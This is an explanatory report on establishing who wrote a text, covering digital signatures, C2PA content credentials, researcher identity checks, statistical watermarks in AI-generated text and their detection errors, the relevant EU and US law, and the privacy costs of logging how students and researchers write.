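A certificate's reliability depends on how the issuer checked the applicant's identity. Some issuers only confirm that the applicant can read mail sent to an address, while others inspect a passport. In the European Union, a "qualified" signature, which requires an accredited provider and a secure device, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. A university can also sign with its own key, which shows that someone with access to that key approved the file.

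If the biologist loses her private key, her old signatures can still be verified, because verification requires only the public key. She has to prove her identity again to get a new key. Someone known only by a key, like the pseudonymous creator of Bitcoin, couldn't do that.

Lending a signing key is harder to notice. If a professor gives an assistant her key so that he can submit papers while she travels, the journal can't tell his signatures from hers. A device that requires a fingerprint makes lending less convenient, but she can still approve papers she hasn't read.

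After a signing key is stolen, the issuer can add its certificate to a public list of withdrawn certificates. The thief may still set a computer's clock back and sign files with dates from before the theft, so any signature dated only by the signer's own clock becomes doubtful. A trusted timestamp from before the theft shows that a signature was made before the key was stolen. A researcher whose signed paper turns out to contain invented data can also falsely blame a thief.

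### Content Credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, maintains a standard for signed records of where a file came from. Under its *Content Credentials* specification, such a record begins with assertions, which are statements about the file, such as which program made it. Software bundles the assertions into a claim and signs it on the signer's behalf. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest.

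The signer is often a company rather than the author. When Claude produces an image, for example, Anthropic attaches a signed note that the file was made or processed with Claude (Anthropic, *How Claude’s text watermark works*, 2026). A valid note shows that Anthropic made this statement about the file, but not who asked for the image or why.

Plain text has no separate place to store a manifest, as an image file or a PDF does. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* covers the three methods in version 2.4 of the standard. A web page can include the manifest in its code or link to it. Structured text, such as a computer program, can hold it in a labelled block that the computer ignores. For ordinary prose, the software encodes the manifest in variation selectors, invisible characters that normally set which of two forms of a symbol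 appears. There are 256 variation selectors, so each can represent one possible value of a byte.

These characters survive copying and pasting but not retyping, and a program that strips unusual characters will delete them. They also break the rules for variation selectors, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Embedded metadata in plain text*. C2PA also lets a publisher keep the manifest in a separate repository, which leaves the text free of these characters but means a reader has to find the matching record.

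A manifest normally contains a hash of the content, so the biologist's paper no longer matches its manifest once a copy editor has changed the text. The journal can sign the edited version and refer back to her original. If a student copies one paragraph of the paper into an essay, nobody can check that paragraph against the hash of the whole. Content Credentials are therefore useful for showing that a published version is the journal's own, but much less useful for prose that people quote and revise.

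### Checking researchers' identities

Some authors and reviewers are not who they say they are, which is a more basic problem for publishers than unsigned papers. A dishonest author can suggest an invented expert as a reviewer and supply an email address that the author controls. *Moving from Identifier to Identity for Researchers* (2026), a guest post on The Scholarly Kitchen, argues that tools for spotting plagiarism or AI text do not address this problem. Its writer belongs to a research integrity group that STM, a trade association of scholarly publishers, set up in late 2023.

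In March 2025 STM proposed a Researcher Identity Verification Framework. The Publication Plan's *Restoring trust in science* (2025) lists the suggested checks: confirming an institutional email address, signing in through ORCID, or showing a document such as a passport. Publishers would choose stricter checks where the risk is greater. STM's *New digital identity framework aims to strengthen research integrity in scholarly publishing* also calls for alternative routes for legitimate researchers who lack one of these.

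ORCID is a registry that gives each researcher a permanent number. Anyone can register, and researchers can fill in much of their own record, so the number alone proves little. "Trust markers" are more useful because other organisations add them, as when a university confirms that it employs the researcher. For editors, ORCID distinguishes checking that a person is who they claim to be, which a passport helps with, from checking that they are a legitimate researcher, which a confirmed job helps with.

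These checks would stop an invented reviewer with a free email account. But they would do little to stop a real researcher who buys a finished paper from a paper mill, a business that sells authorship, because her passport, job and email address are all genuine.

### Proving personhood without a name

Sometimes a journal or website needs to know only that a user is a real person and isn't using several accounts. In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials" for this purpose. An issuer, such as a government office, first checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential from it. It then certifies a secret number on the applicant's phone without seeing it.

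When she registers to comment on papers, her phone uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds a certified number. It also combines the number with the journal's name to produce a code. The code is always the same for that journal, so she can't pose as several people there. Another journal receives a different code, so the two can't compare records to track her. World, a company that Sam Altman co-founded, issues a credential of this kind after scanning a person's irises.

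A credential holder can rent out her phone or let a program use it. She can also submit a chatbot's essay herself, since the credential contains no information about the text. All forms of signing share this limit, so an author can validly sign a paper that a model wrote. Her signature is still useful to the journal because she can't easily deny having submitted the paper if it cites studies that don't exist.

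### Watermarks that favour certain words

A watermark needs no cooperation from the author, because the AI company adds it while the model writes. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the simplest widely studied method. A model writes one token at a time, scoring every token in its vocabulary and picking among the likely ones. Before each pick, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list. It adds a small bonus to the green tokens' scores, so the model chooses them more often. Readers don't notice the watermark because the lists change at every step.

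Someone with the key can rebuild each list and count the green tokens. The detector then calculates

z = (g − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, g is the number of green tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. An unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens by chance. The square root is the standard deviation of g if the tokens behave like independent coin tosses, so z is the number of standard deviations by which g exceeds γT.

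Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the detector counts 130 green words in a 200-word text, with each word a single token. Unmarked texts of this length would average 100 green words, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1, so z is 30 ÷ 7.1, or about 4.2. A threshold of 4 would flag this text, and in theory it would wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts.

Suppose someone replaces half the words at random. The 100 surviving words include about 65 green ones and the 100 new words about 50, so g falls to about 115 and z to about 2.1. To catch this text, the detector would need a threshold of about 2, which would also flag more than 2% of unmarked texts.

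That calculation assumes that replacing one word doesn't affect the lists for its neighbours. In practice, the lists usually depend on earlier words, so each replacement also spoils the evidence from the words after it. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, give the share of the signal that survives as (1 − δ)^(h+1), where δ is the share of words replaced and h is the number of preceding words that set each list. For the 200-word example with half the words replaced:

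| Preceding words used | Share of the signal left | Expected g | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 115 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 25% | 107.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 3% | 101 | 0.1 |

Real edits often cluster in a few paragraphs and leave others intact, so more of the signal may survive than the table suggests. The watermark is also easier to detect in longer texts. In a 5,000-word paper with the same share of green words and half its words replaced, z would still be about 5.3 if each list were set by one preceding word, but only about 0.7 if it were set by four.

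### How SynthID-Text differs

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text chooses each word through a tournament, which *MirrorMark* (2026) describes. The software draws several candidates according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word may appear more than once. It pairs them at random and gives each word a value that depends on the key and the preceding words. The word with the higher value in each pair advances to the next round, where the words get new values.

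Suppose the model is completing "Treated seedlings grew more" and draws "slowly" twice, "gradually" once and "weakly" once:

| Round | Values | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | slowly 0.3, gradually 0.8 | gradually |
| 1 | slowly 0.3, weakly 0.6 | weakly |
| 2 | gradually 0.2, weakly 0.9 | weakly |

The model writes "weakly". After different preceding words the values would differ, and it might write "slowly" instead. A detector with the key recalculates the values of all the words in a text. These average about 0.5 in unmarked text and tend to be higher in marked text.

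The tournament has no effect if all the candidates are the same word. For a version with one round, in which every value is 0 or 1, Delbianco and colleagues give the chance that the chosen word has the value 1 as

½ + (1 − C) ÷ 4

where C is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible words. If two words are equally likely, C is 0.5 and the chance is 62.5%. If the model gives one word a probability of 99%, C is about 0.98 and the chance is 50.5%, hardly better than a coin toss. Formulas and standard phrases in a methods section therefore carry much less of the mark than a free discussion does.

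In *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff objects that a watermark sometimes makes a model choose a less precise word. This is a fair criticism of the green-list method, which changes the model's probabilities. But SynthID-Text draws its candidates from the model's own probabilities and, averaged over possible keys, leaves each word as likely as before. Google compared ratings on about 20 million live Gemini responses and found no statistically significant loss of quality.

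Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, writes in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that SynthID builds on a scheme he proposed at OpenAI in 2022. In that scheme, the key and the preceding words supply the random numbers that the model uses to pick a word. OpenAI's own watermark, textGrain, combines Aaronson's idea with green and red lists, according to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026). textGrain also leaves some ordinary randomness in the choice of words so the model repeats itself less.

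### Short texts, paraphrase and translation

*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's published test results for its textGrain watermark. With the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, it found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones. Detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics, where a writer has less choice of words. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

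The survival formula roughly predicts that collapse. textGrain uses four preceding tokens, so changing a quarter of the tokens at random would leave 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the signal. Delbianco and colleagues simulated another watermark and found that about 200 tokens may be too few for a firm conclusion after ordinary edits. They propose that detectors report "inconclusive" in such cases, in addition to the verdicts "supported" and "not supported".

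Paraphrasing and translation weaken a watermark more than scattered edits do, because they replace nearly every word with one chosen without the key. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove Claude's mark completely but that a full rewrite will. Delbianco and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that, under broad assumptions, any watermark can be removed without reducing the quality of the text. However, many people paste a chatbot's answer without changing it, and a watermark can still reveal this.

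### When unmarked text sets off the detector

A provider may advertise that its detector wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, show that this figure is often an average over all the secret keys the provider could have picked, even though the provider uses only one. In their example, 90% of keys never flag a human text and the other 10% flag one in ten, so the average is 1%. A university that checks 10,000 honest essays with one of the bad keys would wrongly flag about 1,000.

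The researchers tried 1,000 keys for each watermark on up to 10,000 unmarked passages from each of 12 collections. On the collection where each watermark did worst, between 4.5% and 17.1% of its keys wrongly flagged more than 1.5% of the texts. The lowest figure was for textGrain, which the researchers had to rebuild from OpenAI's technical report. Common pairs of words recur in almost all human writing, and if a key happens to put many of them on the green list, unmarked texts look marked. Basing the list on more preceding words reduces the problem but makes editing more likely to destroy the watermark.

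The main published detector for SynthID-Text has a different weakness. It learns from examples of marked and unmarked text, so someone has to set its threshold using a sample of unmarked text. When Dao and colleagues used general web pages as the sample, the detector worked well on similar pages, but with the average key it wrongly flagged more than a third of computer code texts. It stayed within its false-positive limit on about half of the 12 collections and exceeded it with nearly every key on the others. It also got worse as the text became newer than the sample. *TextSeal* (2026) rejects this detector for legal use on similar grounds, because a false positive could amount to a wrongful accusation. Google hasn't disclosed which detector it uses, so its error rate may be lower.

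For most designs, a much stricter threshold solves the problem. If a detector is set so that the average key wrongly flags 0.0025% of texts, at most 1 key in 200 can have a rate above 0.5%, since 0.5% × 0.5% is 0.0025%. With this setting, none of the keys that Dao and colleagues tested had a rate above 1.5%, and the text detectors still found 89% to 99.9% of marked passages of 1,000 tokens. They miss more of the shorter passages, which contain less evidence. A stricter threshold doesn't work for the published SynthID-Text detector, because its error rate depends on the sample.

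*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds that the z-score used to detect watermarks is an imprecise approximation that flags more unmarked text than the formula predicts. A university with access to a detector could measure the actual false-positive rate by running the detector on essays its students wrote before ChatGPT was released.

### Marks on other people's work

A genuine watermark can also mislead. Suppose the biologist writes her paper in Spanish and asks Claude to translate it. Anthropic confirms that the translation will carry a watermark, because Claude chose every English word. The argument and the experiment are hers, but the detector cannot distinguish her paper from one that Claude invented. If an English-speaking colleague asks Claude only to correct grammar, the text will probably contain too few of Claude's words for the detector to find a watermark. A university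 that treated every watermark as misconduct would therefore penalise researchers who write in another language for using AI to translate their work, which many journals allow.

People can also deliberately add a watermark to someone else's work. The crudest way is to change a few words in watermarked text, so that a detector attributes the altered claim to the model. In 2024, Nikola Jovanović, Robin Staab and Martin Vechev showed that outsiders could learn enough from a model's watermarked output to imitate several green-list watermarks for less than $50. A watermark in a paper is therefore weaker evidence that a model wrote it if someone hostile to the author could have put it there.

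Some researchers have designed watermarks that hide a digital signature in a text's wording. Anyone could check the signature, but only the AI provider could create it. This would stop others from forging the watermark, but it still couldn't show whether the AI translated existing text or invented its own.

### Texts without a mark

A missing watermark doesn't show that a human wrote the text, partly because some models never add one. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose files anyone can run, controls the software that picks the words, so they can leave the watermark out. Companies can make this harder by building a mark into the model's files, but older models without one are still available. Text from a model that does add watermarks may also lack one. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, six of its older models may not mark text reliably if a developer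 changes the settings that control how they pick words.

OpenAI's figures show how lopsided the evidence is. Suppose an editor checks a 200-token passage, and half of all AI-written passages come from a marked OpenAI model:

| Result | Chance if a human wrote it | Chance if AI wrote it | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark found | 1% | 40.5% | Multiplies the odds of AI by about 40 |
| No mark found | 99% | 59.5% | Multiplies the odds of a human by about 1.7 |
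| No mark found, after AI users change a quarter of the words | 99% | 91% | Multiplies the odds of a human by about 1.1 |

Outsiders also struggle to confirm that a model is marked at all, so for now the public mostly has to rely on the provider's word. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried a method that needs no key. He asked models to copy some text and then pick one of four words, and looked for shifts in the choice that a watermark would cause. Ten versions of the test found no shift in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is marked. A redesigned test did find one, and one of two other Claude models showed a similar shift after Anthropic began marking it. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and an unmarked model on the researcher's own computer produced a shift of the same size. Desyatirikov therefore calls the result inconclusive.

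### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark the output, including text, so that software can recognise it as artificial. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems that reached the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that day, and older ones had until 2 December 2026. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* says providers don't have to mark content already in circulation before August.

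Marking has to be effective and robust only as far as is technically feasible, given the cost and the type of content. The article exempts systems that help with standard editing without substantially changing the user's text or its meaning, and systems authorised by law to detect or prosecute crime. In July 2026 the European Commission published guidelines on harder cases, such as source code and output meant only for other machines.

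Article 50(2) binds the AI company, so a student who submits a chatbot's essay doesn't break it, though she may break her university's rules. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki's summary, Article 50(4) requires those who publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest to disclose its origin, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A journal article reviewed by humans would probably be exempt.

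Most of the technical detail is in the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which has around 190 signatories by Anthropic's count. Delbianco and colleagues explain that the code calls for an invisible watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens. Other kinds of content generally need signed metadata as well, but text is exempt because metadata is so easily separated from it. Signatories may restrict access to their text detectors while the results remain unreliable, as long as verified experts with a legitimate need can use them. They must make their detection systems work together by 2 February 2027. According to ArentFox Schiff, they must also forbid users to remove the marks.

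Since September 2025, China has required hidden labels in the metadata of AI-generated files and visible labels on some AI-generated text. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text.

### Which companies mark text

Three of the largest providers have announced text watermarks, but they apply them differently. The details for Google come from *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), and those for the other two from Anthropic's and Rijo's accounts:

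| Company | Method | Where the mark appears | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 | Google has published the method but not its keys |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | All 19 Claude models on its current list, worldwide | Eligible organisations, including regulators, researchers and educational institutions |
| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, in a rollout that began in October 2026; elsewhere only if a developer switches it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

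A student in Chicago who uses ChatGPT may therefore submit unmarked text, while one who uses Claude submits marked text. Each detector also recognises only its own company's key, so until the detectors are compatible, a university checking for all three marks would need three separate tests and permission to run them.

### Signing, watermarking and process evidence compared

For most writers, a signature or a watermark takes far less effort than a record of six weeks' work, and neither exposes their drafts. Only process evidence says much about how a person arrived at the text:

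| | Signing | Watermarking | Process evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Seconds per paper, after an identity check | Almost nothing for the writer; the provider maintains the detector | Little to record automatically, but hours for someone to review |
| Coverage | Any file whose author has a key; shows who endorsed that exact version | Fairly long, lightly edited text from models that add a mark | Only work done where a record exists; may include drafts, data and code |
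| Forgery | Hard without the key, but the owner can sign a false claim | Rewriting removes the mark, and others can sometimes imitate it | Easy for a typing history, hard for records that several parties hold |
| Privacy | Usually names the signer | Need not identify the user, but the checker may have to send the text to the provider | Can expose drafts, working hours and typing habits |

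## Privacy and unequal burdens of recording writers

A journal that checks the plant biologist's signature learns that she endorsed her paper. If it also reads her edit history, it may learn things that mostly have no bearing on who wrote the paper: that she writes after midnight, that she first called a rival's experiment worthless, and that she has unpublished results on a second fungus.

### What each record reveals

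| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Edit history | Abandoned opinions, deleted names, working hours, arguments between co-authors |
| Record of pasted text | Websites, documents and chatbots the writer used |
| Keystroke log | Deleted words, if it includes the keys, and possibly the typist's identity, tiredness, mood or illness |
| Laboratory notebook | Unpublished results, failed experiments, details of patients |
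| Chatbot sessions | What the writer didn't know, and any confidential material she pasted in |

Kofi Adisa, who teaches English at a community college in Maryland, describes typing a rant about the subject, deleting it and starting again (MLA-CCCC Joint Task Force on Writing and AI, *What is process tracking and how is it used*, 2024). A full edit history would have kept the deleted text.

Writers can also come under suspicion because of when they work. In *Educators’ and Students’ Perceptions of the Use of Writing Surveillance Tools*, Ujvari and Odeh (2026) asked 22 Palestinian lecturers about a student who started an essay early, left it alone for days and typed a large part of it hours before the deadline. Some lecturers thought the student had just procrastinated, while others thought it very likely that the student had used AI.

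Raw logs are hard to share safely, even for research. The researchers who recorded academics' keystrokes for *ScholaWrite* (2025) worried that particular edits could identify the writers, so two of the researchers labelled the data instead of hiring outsiders. The company that makes a recording tool may also use the text for its own purposes. When Mills tried Grammarly's tool in 2024, the company trained its models on users' data unless they opted out.

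### Parkinson's disease

Condrey developed his zero-knowledge system partly because typing data may expose a writer's health. He states that variation in the timing between keystrokes correlates with the progression of early Parkinson's disease, which impairs movement. Two of the main studies on the subject instead tested whether software could distinguish patients from healthy people by how long they held down each key. Neither tested whether it could tell how far the disease had advanced.

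In *Computer keyboard interaction as an indicator of early Parkinson's disease* (2016), Giancardo, Sánchez-Ferro and colleagues had 42 people with early Parkinson's and 43 without it copy a folk tale in a clinic for about 14 minutes. People usually hold a key down for about a tenth of a second, too short a time to control consciously, and the researchers believe the disease makes these times less consistent. Their program would rate a random patient as more likely to have Parkinson's than a random healthy person 81% of the time.

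In *Detecting Motor Impairment in Early Parkinson’s Disease via Natural Typing Interaction*, Arroyo-Gallego, Ledesma-Carbayo and colleagues (2018) recorded when people pressed and released keys during ordinary typing on laptops at home over about a week. They got enough data from 25 patients and 27 healthy people. The program correctly identified 73% of the patients and 69% of the healthy people, compared with 77% and 72% when people copied a text in the clinic. Key timing therefore seems to help detect Parkinson’s in ordinary typing too, at least in this small group.

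However, the program is far too inaccurate to diagnose anyone. About 1% of people over 60 have Parkinson's. Among 10,000 people in that age group, it would flag 73 of the 100 with the disease and about 3,070 of the 9,900 without it, so only about 2% of those flagged would have Parkinson's. Among students, who are mostly much younger, the share would be far smaller. The studies also excluded people with other conditions that limit the use of their hands or arms, who could add to the false alarms.

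Some results are much better. *Systematic Review Looking at the Use of Technology* cites another study that correctly identified 96% of people with early Parkinson's and 97% of healthy people. There is less evidence on other illnesses. *Diagnostic accuracy of keystroke dynamics as digital biomarkers for fine motor decline* reviews 41 studies, of which 25 covered 3,791 people with Parkinson's, six covered 254 people with mild cognitive impairment or early Alzheimer's disease, and ten covered 374 people with psychiatric disorders.

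A wrong guess about illness can harm a writer if an employer or insurer believes it. Removing the words from a log doesn't prevent people from guessing at a writer's health, because the software that Arroyo-Gallego and colleagues used never recorded which letters people typed.

### Tiredness, mood and identity

The evidence on fatigue is weaker. Giancardo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which software distinguished how 14 healthy people typed when fully awake from how they typed just after being abruptly woken. Abrupt waking has a much stronger effect than ordinary tiredness at the end of a working day.

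Epp, Lippold and Mandryk (2011) built classifiers for 15 emotional states, and those for six of the states (confidence, hesitance, nervousness, relaxation, sadness and tiredness) were 77% to 88% accurate. Condrey cites the study but attributes that accuracy to all 15. Each of the six classifiers chose between only two levels, so guessing could be right half the time. The results came from 12 people who reported their own feelings, far too few to show that a university could read a student's mood from how she types an essay.

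The claim about identity has more support, because companies have long used typing rhythm to strengthen passwords. But *Keystroke dynamics patterns while writing positive and negative opinions* notes that people's typing changes over time, which makes it less reliable for recognising them than physiological measurements.

Checking whether a particular person typed a text takes much less accuracy than identifying an unknown typist. Suppose a program wrongly matches 2% of strangers. If a university compares a log with earlier typing by the student who submitted it, a stranger has a 2% chance of passing as her. If it searches for the typist among 10,000 students, it will get about 200 false matches. An anonymous peer reviewer could be easier to identify, because an author may suspect only five people. If the author obtained the reviewer's keystroke log and samples of all five people's typing,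 the program would have about an 8% chance of wrongly matching any of the four who didn't write the review.

### When typing counts as biometric data in Europe

Typing patterns are not always biometric identifiers under Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, although Condrey also states that they are. Under Article 4(14), data about behaviour are biometric only if technical processing produces them and they allow or confirm someone's unique identification. Article 9 restricts the use of biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". According to Thomas Helbing's *Biometric Data (Article 4(14) GDPR)*, such use is prohibited unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

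The same log can therefore fall inside or outside Article 9, depending on what a university does with it:

| What the university does | Does Article 9 apply? |
|---|---|
| Counts pasted passages and minutes of work | Not on biometric grounds |
| Judges whether a text looks composed or copied | Probably not on biometric grounds |
| Compares the typing with a student's earlier work to confirm that she typed it | Yes |
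| Estimates whether she has Parkinson's | Yes, because this is health data |
| Keeps deleted sentences about her politics or religion | Possibly, because they reveal her beliefs |

Condrey's system would probably fall outside the biometric part of Article 9, since he designed it to show that a human wrote a text without identifying that person.

Regulators differ somewhat. In the UK, the ICO's *Biometrics insight report* lists keystroke analysis for classification and inference among the techniques that may fall outside the legal definition of biometric data. Belgium's regulator appears stricter. WSGR Data Advisor's *Belgian Data Protection Authority Clarifies Key Rules on Biometric Data Processing* (2022) notes that the regulator's recommendation doesn't distinguish between uses, so the regulator may consider all biometric data subject to Article 9.

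A log outside Article 9 is still personal data if it belongs to a named student. The university needs a legal basis and a stated purpose, and it may collect only what that purpose requires. If it collects logs to count pastes and later uses them to check identities, Article 9 then applies.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. Data can count as biometric under the Act even if it doesn't identify anyone, and the European Commission's guidelines include inferring emotion from the way someone types as an example of a banned use. A university in the EU therefore can't use AI to detect nervousness from students' keystrokes, even if the software is accurate.

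### American law and court rulings

In the United States, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) covers schools and universities that receive federal education funds. It lets students inspect their records and limits who else may see them, but it doesn't stop a university from recording keystrokes. FERPA's rules define a biometric record as a record of measurable biological or behavioural characteristics that can be used to recognise a person automatically. A keystroke log might meet this definition even if nobody tries to identify the typist, so a university can't assume that removing names makes its logs anonymous.

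State privacy laws differ in whether they cover keystroke data. The Illinois biometric privacy law covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, hand or face, but not typing. California's consumer privacy law lists keystroke patterns that contain identifying information, but it applies to larger businesses and not to public universities. A 2024 Ohio law restricts school districts from monitoring keystrokes on the devices they issue, with exceptions that include teaching and exam supervision if the school gives notice. It doesn't cover universities.

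American rulings on exam monitoring have mostly concerned cameras. In 2022, a federal judge ruled that Cleveland State University had violated a student's constitutional rights by having him scan his bedroom with a webcam before a chemistry test. The same year, judges dismissed lawsuits against three Illinois universities over exam software. The state's biometric law exempts certain financial institutions, and the universities qualified because they handle student loans.

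A German employer installed software that logged everything a web developer typed, and used the log to dismiss him for doing private work in office hours. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court held that the employer couldn't use the log as evidence, because it had no specific reason to suspect him when it began recording. He had not objected when the company announced that it would monitor its systems, but the court didn't treat his silence as consent. The ruling predates the GDPR and concerns employment, so it doesn't settle what a university may do.

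### Consent when a grade depends on it

Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if a person can refuse without suffering for it. In 2021, Italy's data protection authority fined Bocconi University €200,000 over software that monitored students during remote exams. It found that the students' consent was not a valid legal basis because of the imbalance of power between them and the university. A university can rely on another basis, such as its public duty to hold examinations, but it must then show that the monitoring is necessary. That is difficult if a short conversation with the student would serve the same purpose.

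American instructors can often require students to record their work. Tran, Brown and Price (2026), in *I never knew what Provena did*, studied a programming course at North Carolina State University, where 10% of each homework grade depended on whether a tool called Provena had successfully recorded the student's work. Only 56% of survey respondents said they understood what data it collected. Some thought it only counted keystrokes, and one had not realised it recorded anything. Their agreement to be recorded would not have been well informed even if their grades had not depended on it.

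When the University of Florida (2025) tried Grammarly's tool in courses on engineering and medical writing, students earned no points for using it, and the syllabus included a privacy notice.

But a right to refuse may not be enough. Mills lets her students opt out, but Young (2024), in *Should Instructors Ask Students to Show Document Histories*, reports that none had done so. Mills wondered whether they feared that asking to opt out would look suspicious.

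### Protection or surveillance

Supporters of recording argue that an honest student needs a way to answer a false accusation. Jenny Maxwell of Grammarly calls the company's Authorship tool "an insurance policy". Grammarly built the tool after a student said her professor had wrongly accused her of using AI when she had only used the company's spelling checker. Young reports that the student says she lost a scholarship because of the accusation, and that she later became a paid consultant to Grammarly.

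Mills compares recording students' writing to having them write in class, where teachers also observe them. If a report shows a large paste, she talks to the student. If the student says he dictated the text, she generally believes him after discussing the content. Students who misused AI may rewrite the essay. In one of her informal online polls, 58% of 248 people thought tracking the writing process was fine, and 42% found it intrusive or inappropriate. The poll is weak evidence of wider opinion because the voters were people who happened to see her posts.

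Leonardo Flores, who chairs the English department at Appalachian State University, objects that such tools start from mistrust and that institutions can easily make a voluntary tool compulsory. Watkins says in *When Algorithms Watch You Write* that he would be mortified if someone could see his entire writing process. Potkalitsky argues in *Process Tracking Is Not the Answer* that tracking serves "institutional anxieties" more than it supports students.

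Writing teachers' associations haven't settled the matter. The joint task force to which Adisa, Flores and Mills contributed published their conflicting views without adopting a common position. In March 2026 CCCC, one of the task force's two parent associations, passed a resolution whose preamble rejects "plagiarism surveillance" (*2026 Resolutions*, 2026). But the resolution itself affirms the right of teachers and students to refuse generative AI, and doesn't mention edit histories or keystroke logs.

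The University of Baltimore has tried recording how students write and is now moving towards other evidence. Tiku (2026) reports in the *Washington Post* article *These teachers fight AI cheating* that Rachael Zeleny, who directs the university's writing program, recommended the free app Brisk after a surge in essays that looked AI-generated. Brisk replays a Google Doc and counts its edits, pastes and minutes of work. Zeleny told her instructors that the app was "a Band-Aid". She readily agreed that this was surveillance, but saw no better option for a public university where some classes are online and students can complete others on their own schedule.

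Zeleny then spent months redesigning the advanced writing course. In one assignment, students debate chatbots that play characters at a school board meeting about banning books, and instructors can read both sides of the conversation. Instructors are also starting to ask for handwritten outlines and videos in which students reflect on their work. These are process evidence too, and a video can reveal more about a student than an edit history. But students make them for the instructor to see, whereas Brisk also exposes sentences students thought they had deleted.

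### What students report

Tran and colleagues received usable answers from 73 of the 158 students in the programming course:

| Students' view of Provena | Share |
|---|---|
| Would be happy to keep using it, if it had no bugs | 70% |
| Trusted the instructor to use the data fairly | 78% |
| Feared it might misread their normal habits as suspicious | 50% |
| Felt pressure from being recorded | 22% |
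| Were less willing to experiment or make mistakes | 14% |

The last figure is small but matters in a course where people learn by making mistakes. One student, who tried commands at random to see what worked, feared this would look like AI. Another felt a need "to be right the first time".

The results may be too favourable. Fewer than half the class took part, and one of the researchers designed Provena. The instructors also didn't use the recordings to accuse anyone that semester, so students never saw what happens when instructors do.

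How the records are used seems to matter more than the recording itself. Ujvari and Odeh also surveyed 107 Palestinian students of English. On a scale from 1 to 5, students gave an average of 4.0 to tracking as a help in assessing a writer's development, but 2.8 to using it for punishment or surveillance. Lecturers gave averages of 4.4 and 3.8. When asked whether tracking could invade privacy, students averaged 3.2 and lecturers 2.7, but the difference was not statistically significant.

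These surveys can't show whether recording changes the writing. *IRIS* (2026) offers a little direct evidence from a tool that shows writers their own process. One participant wrote more slowly, and another felt the presence of an "observer", which made the writing feel like a performance. Two people's reactions don't show how common the effect is, but they show that it can occur without a teacher or a grade.

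### Who has the most to explain

A check designed around one person typing at one computer places most of its burden on people who work differently. Suppose that in a class of 200 honest students, 20 dictate or draft on paper. The instructor questions anyone whose text appears in a large block, which includes 18 of these 20 and 9 of the other 180. Two-thirds of the students questioned then come from the tenth of the class that dictates or drafts on paper.

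The answers may also require them to give up privacy. A student who dictates because of a hand injury or dyslexia can clear herself quickly by saying so, but her classmates don't have to discuss their health to get an essay accepted. American disability law requires colleges to make reasonable adjustments, but students generally have to disclose a disability to get them. Liz Losh, another member of the joint task force, points out that students may feel ashamed of having to write long papers on a phone because they don't own a computer.

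On a shared computer, a student's keystroke log may include a sister's messages, and software that checks for consistent typing may then flag the essay as someone else's work. Arroyo-Gallego and colleagues avoided this problem by lending a laptop to anyone who shared a computer, but few universities could do that for every student.

A person writing in English as a second language may have an unusual record because she translated passages from a draft in her first language. To explain the record, she has to reveal how much help she needs with English.

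### Confidential sources and patients

For some researchers, the main danger of recording their writing is to other people. If a sociologist interviews undocumented workers and replaces their names with numbers before she submits her paper, her edit history still contains the names. The same problem arises when a doctor pastes a patient's record into a draft and then removes the identifying details.

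Storing only hashes of drafts may not keep their contents private. If an early draft matched the published paper except for one patient's name, someone with the hash of that draft could insert 10,000 common names into the paper, one at a time, and hash each version until one matched. Software can prevent this by adding a long random secret to the text before hashing it.

Promises of confidentiality may also fail if someone else can demand the records. From 2001, Boston College collected interviews with former members of armed groups in Northern Ireland, who expected the recordings to stay sealed until they died. In 2011 American prosecutors subpoenaed recordings on behalf of British authorities, and the college eventually had to hand some over. An edit history that contains a source's name could be subpoenaed too, and if a journal requested the history, another organisation would have a copy.

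### Limiting collection and access

An author could keep the record herself, decide who sees it, and show it only if someone disputes her work. Timestamps can stop her from altering it afterwards. Annie Chechitelli of Turnitin, which sells an AI detector, objects that cheats would not record themselves. That is a problem if the aim is to catch cheats, but honest people could still use their records to defend themselves.

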